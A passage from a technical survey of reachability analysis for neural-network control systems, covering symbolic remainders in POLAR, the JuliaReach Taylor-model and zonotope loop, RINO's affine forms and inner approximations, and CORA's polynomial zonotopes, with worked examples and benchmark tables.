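The second layer treats this as its input. Its linear part multiplies both error terms by Q₂W₂, and its other terms produce a new interval J₂:

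q₂ + J₂ + (Q₂W₂)J₁ + (Q₂W₂Q₁W₁)I₁.

At each further layer, POLAR multiplies every stored matrix by that layer's QW and stores one new interval. After the last layer, it applies each stored matrix to its interval and sums the resulting boxes to get the remainder of the command.

The enclosure is valid because, for any x₀ and any error r in I₁, applying the linear part of the layer to p(x₀) + r gives the same result as applying it to p(x₀) and r separately and adding the results.

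### What still has to be boxed

This method does not work for nonlinear terms. If a neuron's input is P + e, where P is the polynomial part and e the inherited error, its square is P² + 2Pe + e². The effect of e in the middle term depends on the state, and the last term is not linear in e, so no fixed matrix can represent either. POLAR therefore also computes a box around the total inherited error in each layer. It uses this box to find the range of each neuron's input and to evaluate R, and adds the resulting error to that layer's J. From the next layer on, it stores J symbolically too.

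A small network shows how much this leaves. Its two inputs are 0.2x₁ + r₁ and 0.2x₂ + r₂, where x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1] and the errors r₁ and r₂ range over [−0.01, 0.01]. It has two tanh layers, and in each layer one neuron adds its two inputs and the other subtracts the second from the first. We approximate tanh y by y − y³/3 in both layers, so the linear coefficients are all 1, and we keep every term of the resulting polynomials.

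In the first layer, the errors entering the two neurons are r₁ + r₂ and r₁ − r₂, each within ±0.02. The cubic terms turn these into an additional error of up to 0.0034, and the approximation of tanh adds 0.0016, so J₁ is ±0.005. In the second layer, the first neuron adds the outputs of the previous two, so the linear part of the original errors becomes (r₁ + r₂) + (r₁ − r₂) = 2r₁. In ordinary arithmetic, r₂ can't cancel because both sums have already been replaced with intervals.

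| Source of the error in each output | Ordinary arithmetic | Symbolic remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Original remainder, linear effect | ±0.040 | ±0.020 |
| J₁ from the first layer | ±0.010 | ±0.010 |
| Cubic term and approximation in the second layer | ±0.011 | ±0.011 |
| Total | ±0.061 | ±0.041 |

The last source of error is the same in both columns because, inside the nonlinear terms, the formula encloses (Q₁W₁)I₁ in a box before applying W₂, which gives these terms an error of ±0.05. Multiplying the matrices first would reduce this error to ±0.03 and the cubic term's contribution from about 0.009 to 0.005, but would require an extra matrix product.

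How much remains to be boxed also depends on the point around which the activation polynomial is written. Around the midpoint of a neuron's input range, the linear coefficient is close to the activation's slope and the other terms are small, but this may not hold around zero. For a sigmoid whose input y ranges over [1, 3], the quadratic Taylor polynomial at 2 has a linear coefficient of 0.105 in powers of y − 2 but 0.265 in powers of y. The quadratic term offsets this difference, but interval arithmetic would box that term separately and lose the cancellation.

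ReLU neurons that are active or inactive over the whole set have no nonlinear terms. Their linear coefficients are 1 and 0, respectively, and inherited errors pass through them without boxing.

### The cost

Ordinary propagation takes time proportional to the number of layers. With symbolic remainders, layer i also requires updating the i − 1 matrices stored so far and applying them to their intervals, so the time grows with the square of the number of layers.

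The extra matrix products add little computation for typical controllers, which have few layers. A network with three hidden layers and an output layer needs only six of them per pass, and no matrix has more rows or columns than the widest layer has neurons. In a layer of 64 neurons, a product of two 64 × 64 matrices takes about 260,000 multiplications. Forming the layer's weighted sums takes up to 7.5 million multiplications if each neuron carries an order-4 polynomial in 12 variables, which can have 1,820 terms.

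### Symbolic remainders outside the network

Huang and colleagues adapted the method from the analysis of differential equations. They credit *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2016), which used it to slow the build-up of error from one flowpipe to the next. In that paper, the chain of linear maps comes from successive time steps of the plant instead of successive layers of the network.

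POLAR boxes the remainder at the network's output, even when the network and plant analyses both use symbolic remainders. If an error in the state causes an opposing error in the command, the plant analysis therefore treats the two as unrelated. This is why the remainder in the one-variable example at the start grew by a factor of about 1.5 per control step although the true error shrank, and symbolic remainders inside the network do not prevent that growth.

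A chain of time steps can also be much longer than a chain of layers, so storing every matrix can take a lot of memory. Shen and Chou keep only a short symbolic history between the plant's time steps. Inside the network, they achieve a similar effect with a different method. They treat the input's remainder as an additional network input, compute linear bounds on the output in terms of both inputs, and box the remainder's contribution only after the last layer.

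Another option is to turn a large remainder into a new polynomial variable. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) does this in Verisig for controllers that contain no neural network. These controllers choose each command by running a few steps of gradient descent on a cost function, which gives a chain of computations much like a network's layers. When the remainder of a predicted state exceeds a threshold, the tool replaces the remainder with a variable that ranges over the same interval. Unlike a stored matrix, a variable can also track the error through squares and products. But each new variable makes the polynomials larger, so the tool later bounds all terms that contain these variables and adds the bounds to the remainder.

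Le and colleagues combine symbolic remainders with a form of shrink wrapping that treats the controller's variables separately from the plant's. They tested both techniques over 50 control steps on a two-dimensional quadcopter and on a cart that balances a pole. Shrink wrapping mattered most, because without it the bounds were too loose to verify anything. The quadcopter's sets stayed fairly tight without symbolic remainders. The cart needed them more because its controller plans further ahead and the formula for one component of the gradient has more than 31,000 terms in its numerator alone. The analysis took more than five hours even though the initial sets were tiny, with the cart's position known to within 0.0001.

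### The quadrotor experiment

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of symbolic remainders in POLAR using a quadrotor with 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and angular velocity. They trained a controller with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons that outputs three commands. The analysis covers 50 control steps. Six of the variables can start anywhere within a given radius of their central values.

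The table gives the width of the altitude's remainder after the last step, in thousandths, for four versions of POLAR. One uses plain Taylor-model arithmetic, another adds symbolic remainders, a third instead adds the choice between a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial for each neuron, and the last adds both. A dash means that POLAR could not complete all 50 steps.

| Initial radius | Order | Plain | Bernstein option | Symbolic remainders | Both |
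|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 0.1 | 2 | – | 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 4 | – | – | – | 37 |

At radius 0.1 and order 3, symbolic remainders alone made the remainder about eight times narrower, while the Bernstein option alone narrowed it by about 6 percent. Raising the order from 3 to 4 helped only slightly more than the Bernstein option. A higher order and better activation polynomials mainly reduce new errors, so most of the remainder in the plain version must come from how it carries earlier errors forward.

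The advantage of symbolic remainders is smaller for wider initial sets. At order 4, they narrow the remainder by a factor of about 8 at radius 0.05 and 5.4 at radius 0.2. This fits the derivation, because a wider set enlarges the nonlinear terms, which still have to be boxed.

These figures describe only the remainder, not the whole reachable set. At radius 0.1, each uncertain variable starts in a range 0.2 wide, so even the plain remainder of 0.0018 is small by comparison, and an eightfold reduction would hardly change a picture of the reachable set. The reduction matters because remainders compound, and at radius 0.4 they determine whether the analysis finishes. At that radius, no version finished with order 2 or 3, and only the combination of both techniques finished with order 4. At radius 0.2, no version finished with order 2.

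Symbolic remainders usually saved time as well. At radius 0.2 and order 4, the running time fell from 761 to 403 seconds. Huang and colleagues explain that tighter enclosures leave less of the state space to explore, which saves more time than the extra matrix operations add. Symbolic remainders alone made the analysis slower in only one setting, radius 0.05 with order 2, where the running time rose from 229 to 233 seconds.

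Verisig 2.0 addresses the same problem with preconditioning and shrink wrapping, but these were not enough for this system. Verisig 2.0's remainders had reached about 10¹⁵ by the fourth control step.

### Why POLAR rarely chose Bernstein polynomials

One run contains 9,600 activation functions because it passes through 192 neurons in each of 50 control steps. With both techniques on, POLAR used no Bernstein polynomials at radii 0.05 and 0.1 with orders 3 and 4. At radius 0.4 and order 4, it used them for 3.25 percent of the activation functions, or about 310. The highest share in any run with both techniques was 4.8 percent, at radius 0.1 and order 2.

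According to Huang and colleagues, symbolic remainders also make Bernstein polynomials less useful by keeping the neurons' input ranges narrow. On a narrow range, Taylor and Bernstein polynomials are about equally accurate, but the Lagrange bound on the Taylor error is tighter than the sampled bound on the Bernstein error. Without symbolic remainders, POLAR chose Bernstein polynomials for 3.6 to 9.7 percent of the activation functions.

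At radius 0.2 and order 4, POLAR used a Bernstein polynomial for only 0.07 percent of the activation functions, about seven in the whole run, yet the remainder became 12 percent narrower. At radius 0.1 and order 2, the Bernstein option halved the remainder even when POLAR also used symbolic remainders. Bernstein polynomials and symbolic remainders therefore matter most when the analysis is close to failing. The controller has only sigmoid neurons, so the experiment provides no evidence about ReLU networks.

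### Scaling with the network and the initial set

Huang and colleagues also tested controllers with two to five hidden layers of 64, 100, 150 or 200 neurons each, or 128 to 1,000 hidden neurons in total, using an initial radius of 0.05. POLAR proved in every case that the quadrotor reaches its target at the 50th step, with running times of up to roughly 2,500 seconds.

The method scales well to large networks because each polynomial's size depends only on the order and the number of state variables. Each extra neuron adds a polynomial but does not lengthen the existing ones. Widening every layer increases computation more than adding layers does, because the number of weights between two layers grows with the square of their width.

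The initial radius has a stronger effect. These are the results for the original network at order 4, with both techniques:

| Initial radius | Time (s) | Remainder width (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 270 | 0.062 |
| 0.1 | 304 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 396 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 1,533 | 37 |

The first two doublings of the radius increase the running time by 13 and 30 percent, and the third almost quadruples it. Huang and colleagues attribute the increase to POLAR having to keep more polynomial terms, since fewer are negligible on a wide set.

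The remainder grows even faster, by a factor of about 46 in the last doubling of the radius. Each doubling multiplies the lowest-degree terms that an order-4 model discards by 32, so if those terms dominate, truncation in a single step does not fully explain the increase. Feedback probably explains the rest, since a larger remainder widens the neurons' input ranges, which increases their approximation errors and boxed nonlinear terms in the next control step.

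## Joining Taylor models of the plant to zonotope analysis of the network

POLAR and Verisig 2.0 attach a polynomial in the initial state to every neuron, which takes a lot of computation when the plant has many state variables. Schilling and colleagues use Taylor models only for the plant and analyse the network with zonotopes, which require little more than matrix multiplication. They implemented the method in JuliaReach, a reachability toolbox written in Julia.

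The hard part is converting between Taylor models and zonotopes at every control step. If each conversion put a box around the set, the error would build up quickly. Schilling and colleagues use a special type of zonotope that converts exactly to a Taylor model, and they keep the state's old Taylor model instead of rebuilding it from a zonotope.

### Passing a zonotope through a network

Take the zonotope from the opening section, with centre (2, 1.5) and generators (−0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8), (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3), and a ReLU neuron whose input is y = x₁ − x₂. Applying this weighted sum to the centre and each generator gives

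y = 0.5 − 0.8ζ₁ − 0.4ζ₂ + 0.3ζ₃ − 0.3ζ₄,

so y lies in 0.5 ± 1.8, or [−1.3, 2.3]. This range is exact. A box around the zonotope would have given [−2.1, 3.1].

The ReLU then bends the set. For a neuron whose input ranges over [a, b] with a < 0 < b, JuliaReach uses a rule that Singh and colleagues published in 2018. It encloses the output in λy + μ ± μ, where

λ = b/(b − a) and μ = −ab/(2(b − a)).

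POLAR-Express's exact ReLU rule gives this same band at degree 1. In the example, λ is 0.64 and μ is 0.42, so the output lies in [−0.83, 2.3]. A ReLU cannot output negative values, but the band must include them because its two bounding lines are parallel.

The term ±μ becomes a new generator with its own scaling number. Later layers multiply this generator by their weights like any other, so one neuron's error can partly cancel when it reaches a later neuron through several paths. POLAR needs symbolic remainders to get this effect.

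### Structured zonotopes

A zonotope in n dimensions is structured if its generator matrix has the form [M D], where M is an n × n matrix and D is an n × n diagonal matrix. The columns of M can point in any direction, while those of D point along the axes and describe a box. The example above is structured, with

M = (−0.5 0.4; 0.3 0.8) and D = (0.3 0; 0 0.3),

where semicolons separate the rows. JuliaReach's *ZonotopeMD* is a data type for such sets that also allows M to have more columns.

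A Taylor model with linear polynomials has the same structure. Its linear coefficients correspond to M, and its remainder corresponds to D. Converting a structured zonotope to a Taylor model therefore loses nothing. In the example, the result is

p₁ = 2 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + [−0.3, 0.3]
p₂ = 1.5 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + [−0.3, 0.3],

with x₁ and x₂ now standing for variables that range over [−1, 1]. Further slanted generators would need further variables, because a remainder can only describe a box.

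The opposite conversion is exact only for linear polynomials. Schilling and colleagues start from the Taylor model

p₁ = 0.6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7
p₂ = 0.6x₂² + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 1.2,

with no remainder. The constants give a preliminary centre of (1.7, 1.2), and the linear coefficients give M. Each quadratic term ranges over [0, 0.6], or 0.3 ± 0.3. Adding 0.3 to each coordinate moves the centre to (2, 1.5), and the two radii of 0.3 go into D. Any remainder would also go into D. The result is the structured zonotope above.

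The zonotope no longer records how the quadratic terms depend on x₁ and x₂. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, the original polynomials give the single point (1.7, 1.2), while the converted model allows a square 0.6 wide. The set as a whole grows too:

| Coordinate | True range | Range of the zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| First | [1.20, 3.20] | [0.80, 3.20] |
| Second | [0.63, 2.90] | [0.10, 2.90] |

The upper ends are exact because the linear and quadratic terms reach their maximum at the same point, but the terms reach their minimum at different points, so the lower ends are too low. In p₁, for instance, −0.5x₁ is smallest at x₁ = 1, while 0.6x₁² is smallest at x₁ = 0.

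The loss also depends on where the variables are centred. *Overapproximation*, a page of the JuliaReach documentation, converts a Taylor model to a zonotope. One coordinate is 0.9 + 3t + t² with remainder ±0.5 and t in [−3, 1]. The squared term ranges over [0, 9], and the zonotope is 22 wide in that coordinate. With s = t + 1, which ranges over [−2, 2], the same polynomial is −1.1 + s + s² and the width falls to 9, compared with a true width of 7.25. Schilling and colleagues' algorithm avoids most of this loss because it first rescales every variable to [−1, 1].

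### The loop in JuliaReach

Suppose the plant has n state variables and m commands. At each control time, the algorithm performs these steps:

1. Evaluate the last flowpipe at the control time, which gives a Taylor model X of the state.
2. Convert X to a structured zonotope and rescale it for the network if necessary.
3. Pass the zonotope through the network, and rescale the output.
4. Reduce the output to a structured zonotope with 2m generators.
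5. Convert this zonotope to a Taylor model U of the commands.
6. Merge X and U into one Taylor model with n + m components, and integrate the plant over the control step with u̇ = 0.

Step 4 is necessary because every ReLU neuron that may switch between active and inactive adds a generator. JuliaReach uses Antoine Girard's method, which keeps the generators that a box would represent worst and encloses the others in a box. This can lose relations between commands, but it loses nothing when there is only one command, because the output is then an interval.

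Step 5 is exact. Step 2 loses the nonlinear terms, but only in the copy of the state that goes into the network. Step 6 uses the original Taylor model X, which still has those terms, so the plant analysis does not start from the enlarged set.

The algorithm needs no access to the internals of the two analysers, which only have to return their full sets instead of boxes. JuliaReach can therefore use a better network analysis or integrator without changing the loop.

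### Which relations survive

The Taylor model U has one variable for each command and shares none with X, so the relation between the state and the command is lost. Relations between state variables, including nonlinear ones, survive from one control step to the next, and so does much of the state's dependence on the initial state. The matrix M also preserves some of the relations between commands.

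In the one-variable plant from the opening section, x′ = x − 0.5u, the network's output u lies in x + [−0.1, 0.1], with x in [−1, 1]. As a zonotope, the output is the interval [−1.1, 1.1], which converts to 1.1v with a new variable v in [−1, 1]. This conversion loses the output's dependence on x, so the next state, x − 0.55v, ranges over ±1.55, as in interval arithmetic. A Taylor model of the network would give ±0.55. JuliaReach therefore combines a function enclosure of the plant with a range enclosure of the network.

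The zonotope analysis could avoid this loss, because the scaling numbers that describe the state also appear in the zonotope for the output. It could return x + 0.1v instead of 1.1v. This linear function enclosure would let the plant analysis cancel the state against the command. The published algorithm, however, takes only the set of outputs and gives it fresh variables. Shen and Chou keep this kind of dependence by joining Taylor models of the plant to linear bounds on the network.

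The merge also needs care after the first control step. Schilling and colleagues justify it by saying that X does not depend on the commands, but the state x − 0.55v depends on the previous command. Reusing v for the next command would treat two separate uncertainties as equal, and they could cancel when they should not. A sound implementation can either bound the terms in v and add the bounds to the remainder, or introduce new variables at every step. The first option loses relations between state variables that come from a shared command, and the second makes the polynomials longer. Schilling and colleagues do not specify which option JuliaReach uses.

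### Results on the competition benchmarks

Schilling and colleagues compared JuliaReach with Sherlock on six of the seven problems from the 2021 ARCH-COMP competition, using a laptop with a four-core processor. They left out the seventh, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because it runs in discrete time and switches between several networks.

| Problem | State variables | Hidden neurons | Commands | Control steps | Sherlock (s) | JuliaReach (s) |
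|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (unicycle model) | 4 | 500 | 2 | 50 | 526 | 93 |
| Tora | 4 | 300 | 1 | 20 | 30 | 2,040 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 1 | 50 | 4 | 1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 50 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 50 | 2 | 20 | 6, diverged | 4 |
| Airplane | 12 | 220 | 6 | 20 | 169, diverged | 29 |

Sherlock requires a ReLU on the output layer as well, so Schilling and colleagues changed the controllers of the last four problems. Because the changed controllers do not meet the original specifications, these four rows compare only running times and the size of the computed sets.

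JuliaReach's main advantage is with controllers that output several commands, which Sherlock has to analyse one at a time. On the double pendulum, Sherlock diverged after the first control step. When Schilling and colleagues split each dimension of the initial set into 30,000 pieces, it still diverged after seven steps. On the airplane problem, it diverged after ten steps, even with the smaller initial set they had chosen.

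JuliaReach had to split the initial set for two of the problems. In one, the car must be inside a target region after ten seconds, and simulations enter it only at the last moment. Without splitting, JuliaReach proved the property for three of the four state variables, but its lower bound on the car's second coordinate fell slightly below the permitted −0.2. JuliaReach then split the first coordinate into three intervals and the car's angle into eight, and proved the property for all 24 resulting problems, which took about four seconds each. Sherlock did not need to split the initial set for this problem.

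Tora was much harder. JuliaReach split the four variables into 4, 4, 3 and 5 parts, or 240 boxes in total, and took 34 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for Sherlock. Schilling and colleagues attribute this to coarse zonotope results for the network. The missing relation between state and command probably also contributes, as it did when Flow* used only Sherlock's output ranges. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also note in *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (2021) that the uncertainty in x₃ and x₄ grows quickly in a set-based analysis.

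The method performs best on cruise control. In the competition, JuliaReach verified the original ReLU controller for the lead car's full starting range of 20 in half a second, without splitting. Verisig 2.0 took 529 seconds on 40 cores for a twentieth of that range, although it used a tanh controller.

Schilling and colleagues describe JuliaReach as the first tool to analyse all the competition's problems successfully. Johnson and colleagues report that it verified three properties and disproved four. A disproof needs only one trajectory that violates the property, so for the two pendulums and the airplane JuliaReach started from a single corner of the initial set. It used reachability analysis, as CORA did, to establish violations within 4 to 11 control steps. For the collision-avoidance system, it ran ten simulations with custom code. The wide initial sets that make verification difficult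 therefore mattered in only three of the seven results, and two of those three needed splitting.

### RINO: affine forms for both plant and network

Goubault and Putot's *RINO* avoids the conversion by using zonotopes for both the plant and the network. It represents each quantity as an affine form, which is a centre plus multiples of variables ζ₁, ζ₂, … in [−1, 1]. A zonotope is a list of affine forms that share these variables. The command keeps the state's variables, so terms in the same variable can cancel when the plant's equation combines the command and the state.

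In the one-variable example, let the state be ζ and the command ζ + 0.1ε₁, where ε₁ is a new variable for the network's error. The next state is

ζ − 0.5(ζ + 0.1ε₁) = 0.5ζ − 0.05ε₁,

which lies in ±0.55. In the second step, the command is 0.5ζ − 0.05ε₁ + 0.1ε₂, and the new state is 0.25ζ − 0.025ε₁ − 0.05ε₂, or ±0.325. This is the best possible bound, whereas standard Taylor-model arithmetic gave ±0.375. An affine form keeps a separate variable for each error, so half of the first error cancels.

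RINO approximates the plant's motion with a Taylor expansion in time. The coefficients are derivatives of the state, which RINO obtains from the plant's equation by automatic differentiation and evaluates with affine forms. It accounts for the error by bounding the next derivative over the whole time step. The result can be a high-degree polynomial in time but is only linear in the initial state. A JuliaReach flowpipe can also contain products and powers of the initial state variables, which matter more when the initial set is wide.

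RINO builds sigmoid and tanh from the exponential function and division, and encloses each operation in an affine form. It requires differentiable activation functions, so it cannot analyse ReLU networks.

### Inner approximations

RINO also computes inner approximations, which are sets that contain only reachable states. If an inner approximation of a state variable's range includes an unsafe value, some initial state leads to that value, so the system is unsafe. An enclosure can prove the system unsafe only if it lies entirely within the unsafe set. The difference between the enclosure and the inner approximation also bounds how much the enclosure overestimates the reachable set.

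The method uses the mean-value theorem. If a function f has one input that ranges over c ± r, and its slope always has the same sign and an absolute value between m and M, then f changes by at least m·r and at most M·r between the centre and each end. Its range therefore contains f(c) ± m·r, the inner approximation, and lies within f(c) ± M·r, the outer approximation. For f(x) = x² on [1, 2], the centre is 1.5 and the slope lies between 2 and 4, so the inner approximation is [1.25, 3.25] and the outer one is [0.25, 4.25]. The true range is [1, 4].

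In a closed loop, f maps the initial state to the state at a later time. With several inputs, their m·r terms add up. RINO obtains the slopes by differentiating through both the plant's motion and the network, and encloses them in affine forms. It can only enclose f(c) in an interval [q₁, q₂], which shrinks the guaranteed range to [q₂ − m·r, q₁ + m·r]. This range is empty if [q₁, q₂] is wider than 2m·r, so we cannot tell from an empty inner approximation whether the system is safe.

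On benchmark 1 with a sigmoid controller, Goubault and Putot checked the requirement that x₁ never exceeds 1. The enclosure crossed this limit, which alone could have been a false alarm, but the inner approximation also crossed it, which proved that the violation was real.

Inner approximations were harder to obtain at the end of the runs. For the tanh controller on Tora, the final enclosure of x₁ was 0.026 wide and the inner approximation was 0.013 wide, so the enclosure was at most about twice as wide as the true range. The inner approximations for x₃ and x₄ were empty. RINO found none for any variable of benchmarks 2 and 5. Joint inner approximations of several variables were even harder to obtain, because the reachable states on benchmark 1 shrink almost to a curve, which leaves hardly any room for a two-dimensional inner set.

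### RINO's speed and precision

Goubault and Putot ran RINO, Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN* on the same laptop. RINO's times include the inner approximations. The last two columns compare the widths of the final enclosures. A value above 1 means RINO's enclosure was narrower. Each range covers all the state variables.

| System | RINO (s) | Verisig 2.0 (s) | ReachNN* (s) | Width, Verisig 2.0 / RINO | Width, ReachNN* / RINO |
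|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1, sigmoid | 0.8 | 81 | 67 | 1.1–1.4 | 2.3–4.4 |
| Benchmark 2, sigmoid | 0.2 | 17 | 26 | 0.6–2.6 | 4.1–5.1 |
| Benchmark 3, tanh | 1.7 | 96 | 137 | 1.0 | 1.0–2.9 |
| Benchmark 4, tanh | 0.1 | 18 | 21 | 1.0–1.1 | 1.3–9.0 |
| Benchmark 5, tanh | 3.8 | 1,388 | 34 | 1.0 | 1.9–8.3 |
| Cruise control, tanh | 7.7 | 3,829 | timed out | 0.7–1.1 | – |

RINO was between 58 and 501 times faster than Verisig 2.0 on these systems and usually about as precise. Part of the speedup comes from longer time steps. RINO used steps of 0.05, while Verisig 2.0 needed steps of at most 0.02, and often 0.005 or less, because its enclosures became too large at 0.05. Verisig 2.0 also seems to have run unusually slowly on the laptop used for the comparison. On benchmark 5 with tanh, Ivanov and colleagues reported 168 seconds on a single core, an eighth of its time on the laptop.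 RINO took 3.8 seconds, which is still 44 times faster.

Shorter steps can make RINO less precise, because it encloses the set in new affine forms at every step. Goubault and Putot describe the precision as relatively stable, but on benchmark 1 with tanh, reducing the step from 0.05 to 0.01 made the final enclosure twice as wide for x₁ and four times as wide for x₂. At the shorter step, Verisig 2.0 gave narrower enclosures than RINO for both variables.

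The published comparison also includes Tora. With the tanh controller, RINO's final enclosure of x₃ is [−0.372, −0.343] and Verisig 2.0's is [−0.416, −0.386]. These intervals do not overlap, so the two tools cannot have analysed the same problem. Goubault and Putot list a control step of 0.1 for Tora, whereas ReachNN's version of the benchmark uses 0.5, which may explain the difference.

They did not compare RINO with JuliaReach, partly because they considered running times hard to compare between compiled C++ and Julia code. The choice of benchmarks would also have affected which tool did better, since RINO cannot handle the ReLU controllers on which Schilling and colleagues tested JuliaReach. They tested RINO only on small initial sets, at most 0.2 wide in each variable except the two cars' positions, so the experiments show little about how well linear dependence on the initial state works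 for wide sets.

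## Polynomial zonotopes and linear bounds as controller enclosures

RINO's affine forms let the command cancel against the state, but they are only linear in the initial state. Polynomial zonotopes also allow this cancellation and can describe curved sets. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis, uses them for both the network and the plant. Other recent tools instead enclose the whole network between two linear functions, which takes less computation and suits graphics processors.

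### The definition, next to a Taylor model

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, define a polynomial zonotope as the set of all points

c + Σᵢ (α₁^E(1,i) · … · α_p^E(p,i)) · Gᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼ · Hⱼ,

where every α and β ranges independently over [−1, 1] and the exponents E(k, i) are whole numbers. The vectors Gᵢ are the dependent generators, because one α can appear in several terms. The vectors Hⱼ are the independent generators, each with its own β. A two-dimensional example is

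(4, 4) + α₁·(2, 0) + α₂·(1, 2) + α₁³α₂·(2, 2) + β₁·(1, 0).

Reading off the two coordinates turns it into a Taylor model:

p₁ = 4 + 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁³x₂ + [−1, 1]
p₂ = 4 + 2x₂ + 2x₁³x₂ + [0, 0].

| Polynomial zonotope | Taylor model with variables in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|
| Centre c | Constant terms |
| Factor α_k | Variable x_k |
| Dependent generator and its exponents | Coefficients of one monomial, one for each coordinate |
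| Independent generators | Remainder |

The two representations differ only in the last row. A Taylor model's remainder is a box, while a polynomial zonotope can have any number of independent generators pointing in any direction. Every Taylor model therefore converts exactly to a polynomial zonotope once its variables are rescaled. Converting a polynomial zonotope to a Taylor model requires either enclosing a slanted generator, such as β·(1, 1), in a box or adding a variable for it.

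Slanted generators help because a weight matrix maps them exactly. POLAR's symbolic remainders work the same way inside the network, since a stored matrix applied to a box is a zonotope. Kochdumper and colleagues say that rapid remainder growth is the bottleneck of both Verisig 2.0 and POLAR. This is only partly fair to POLAR, which limits the growth between layers but encloses the error in a box at the network's output, whereas CORA can carry the generators into the plant.

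### How CORA analyses a network

CORA follows the same layer-by-layer steps as Verisig's Taylor method and POLAR. It approximates each activation function with a quadratic a₁y² + a₂y + a₃ over the neuron's input range [l, u] and adds the approximation error as a new independent generator.

Kochdumper and colleagues fit sigmoid and tanh by least squares at ten evenly spaced points, which usually worked better than a second-order Taylor expansion. For ReLU they prefer the formula

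u(y − l)²/(u − l)².

If the midpoint of [l, u] is not positive, this is the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial, for instance (y + 1)²/4 on [−1, 1]. The formula is poor for lopsided intervals. On [−0.1, 1.9] its error band is 0.43 wide, while the band between two parallel lines is only 0.095 wide. CORA can try several approximations, including the parallel lines, and keep the one with the smallest error.

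CORA computes exact bounds on the ReLU error, because the error is quadratic on each side of zero and its extremes are easy to find. For sigmoid and tanh, CORA samples the error and widens the sampled range by 0.001 at each end. For a sigmoid neuron whose input stays within ±0.1, that 0.001 is about 170 times the true error.

Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is 0.6α + 0.4β, so that it lies in [−1, 1]. Inserting it into 0.25y² + 0.5y + 0.25 gives

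0.25 + 0.3α + 0.2β + 0.09α² + 0.12αβ + 0.04β².

CORA keeps the terms in α and α² as dependent generators, and β keeps its coefficient of 0.2. The product αβ becomes a new independent factor. Since β² lies in [0, 1], its term becomes 0.02 plus another factor times 0.02. The approximation error, [−0.25, 0], contributes −0.125 ± 0.125. The result is

0.145 + 0.3α + 0.09α² + 0.2β₁ + 0.12β₂ + 0.02β₃ + 0.125β₄.

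For a fixed α, the uncertainty is ±0.465, slightly less than the ±0.485 that standard Taylor-model arithmetic gave for the same neuron. The larger benefit comes in the next layer, where contributions from the same β can cancel.

The number of dependent generators grows quickly. A quadratic approximation turns h of them into h + h(h + 1)/2, so 20 become 230 after one layer and 26,795 after two, if no terms have the same exponents. CORA merges terms with the same exponents and encloses the least important generators in a simpler set. In later layers, it can also switch to linear approximations, which create no products. For a collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic approximations only in the first two. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA can now refine its neuron approximations automatically.

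At each control time, CORA joins the set of states to the set of commands without renaming the factors they share. For the one-variable plant x′ = x − 0.5u, this gives the same bounds as RINO's affine forms, ±0.55 after the first step and ±0.325 after the second, if later steps keep every factor. JuliaReach, which uses a fresh variable for the command, gives a bound of ±1.55 after the first step.

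### Are polynomial zonotopes function enclosures?

Wang and colleagues classify CORA as a range method. They argue that a polynomial zonotope is not a function enclosure because its variables are not the variables of the function that maps initial states to later states.

Kochdumper and colleagues prove only that their sets contain all reachable states, which does not establish which initial state each reachable state came from. For example, the expressions α and −α both describe the set [−1, 1], but if α stands for the initial state, the first leaves every state unchanged and the second flips its sign. For simplicity, Kochdumper and colleagues also omit the identifier vector, a list of labels that records which α is which.

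The calculation can also produce a function enclosure if the initial state is written in terms of α and every later operation keeps α's meaning. Fixing α then picks out one initial state, and the β terms bound the error for that state. CORA already relies on shared factors when it joins the state to the command.

Taylor models can lose the property too. Wang and colleagues classify Verisig 2.0 as a function method, but its shrink wrapping replaces the variables with new ones that no longer identify the initial state. The classification should therefore depend on how an algorithm treats its variables, not on whether it uses Taylor models or polynomial zonotopes.

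*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) defines sets using symbols s₁, s₂, …, each with a unique number as its label and an unknown value in [−1, 1]. A symbolic zonotope is a linear expression in these symbols, and a symbolic polynotope is a polynomial one. Because the labels identify repeated symbols, s₁ − s₁ is 0, while s₁ − s₂ ranges over [−2, 2].

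One of their examples is the plant x′ = sin x − u + 0.1w, with x in [0, 1] and a disturbance w in [−1, 1]. The three parts are

- x = 0.5 + 0.5s₁, so sin x lies in 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄
- u = 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂, an enclosure of a small network
- w = s₅.

Together they give x′ = 0.35 + 0.22s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.03s₄ + 0.1s₅, which lies in 0.35 ± 0.45. If the command had its own symbol in place of s₁, the radius would be 0.85. The expression also bounds the next state from a single initial state. For x = 0, s₁ is −1, so the next state lies in 0.13 ± 0.23.

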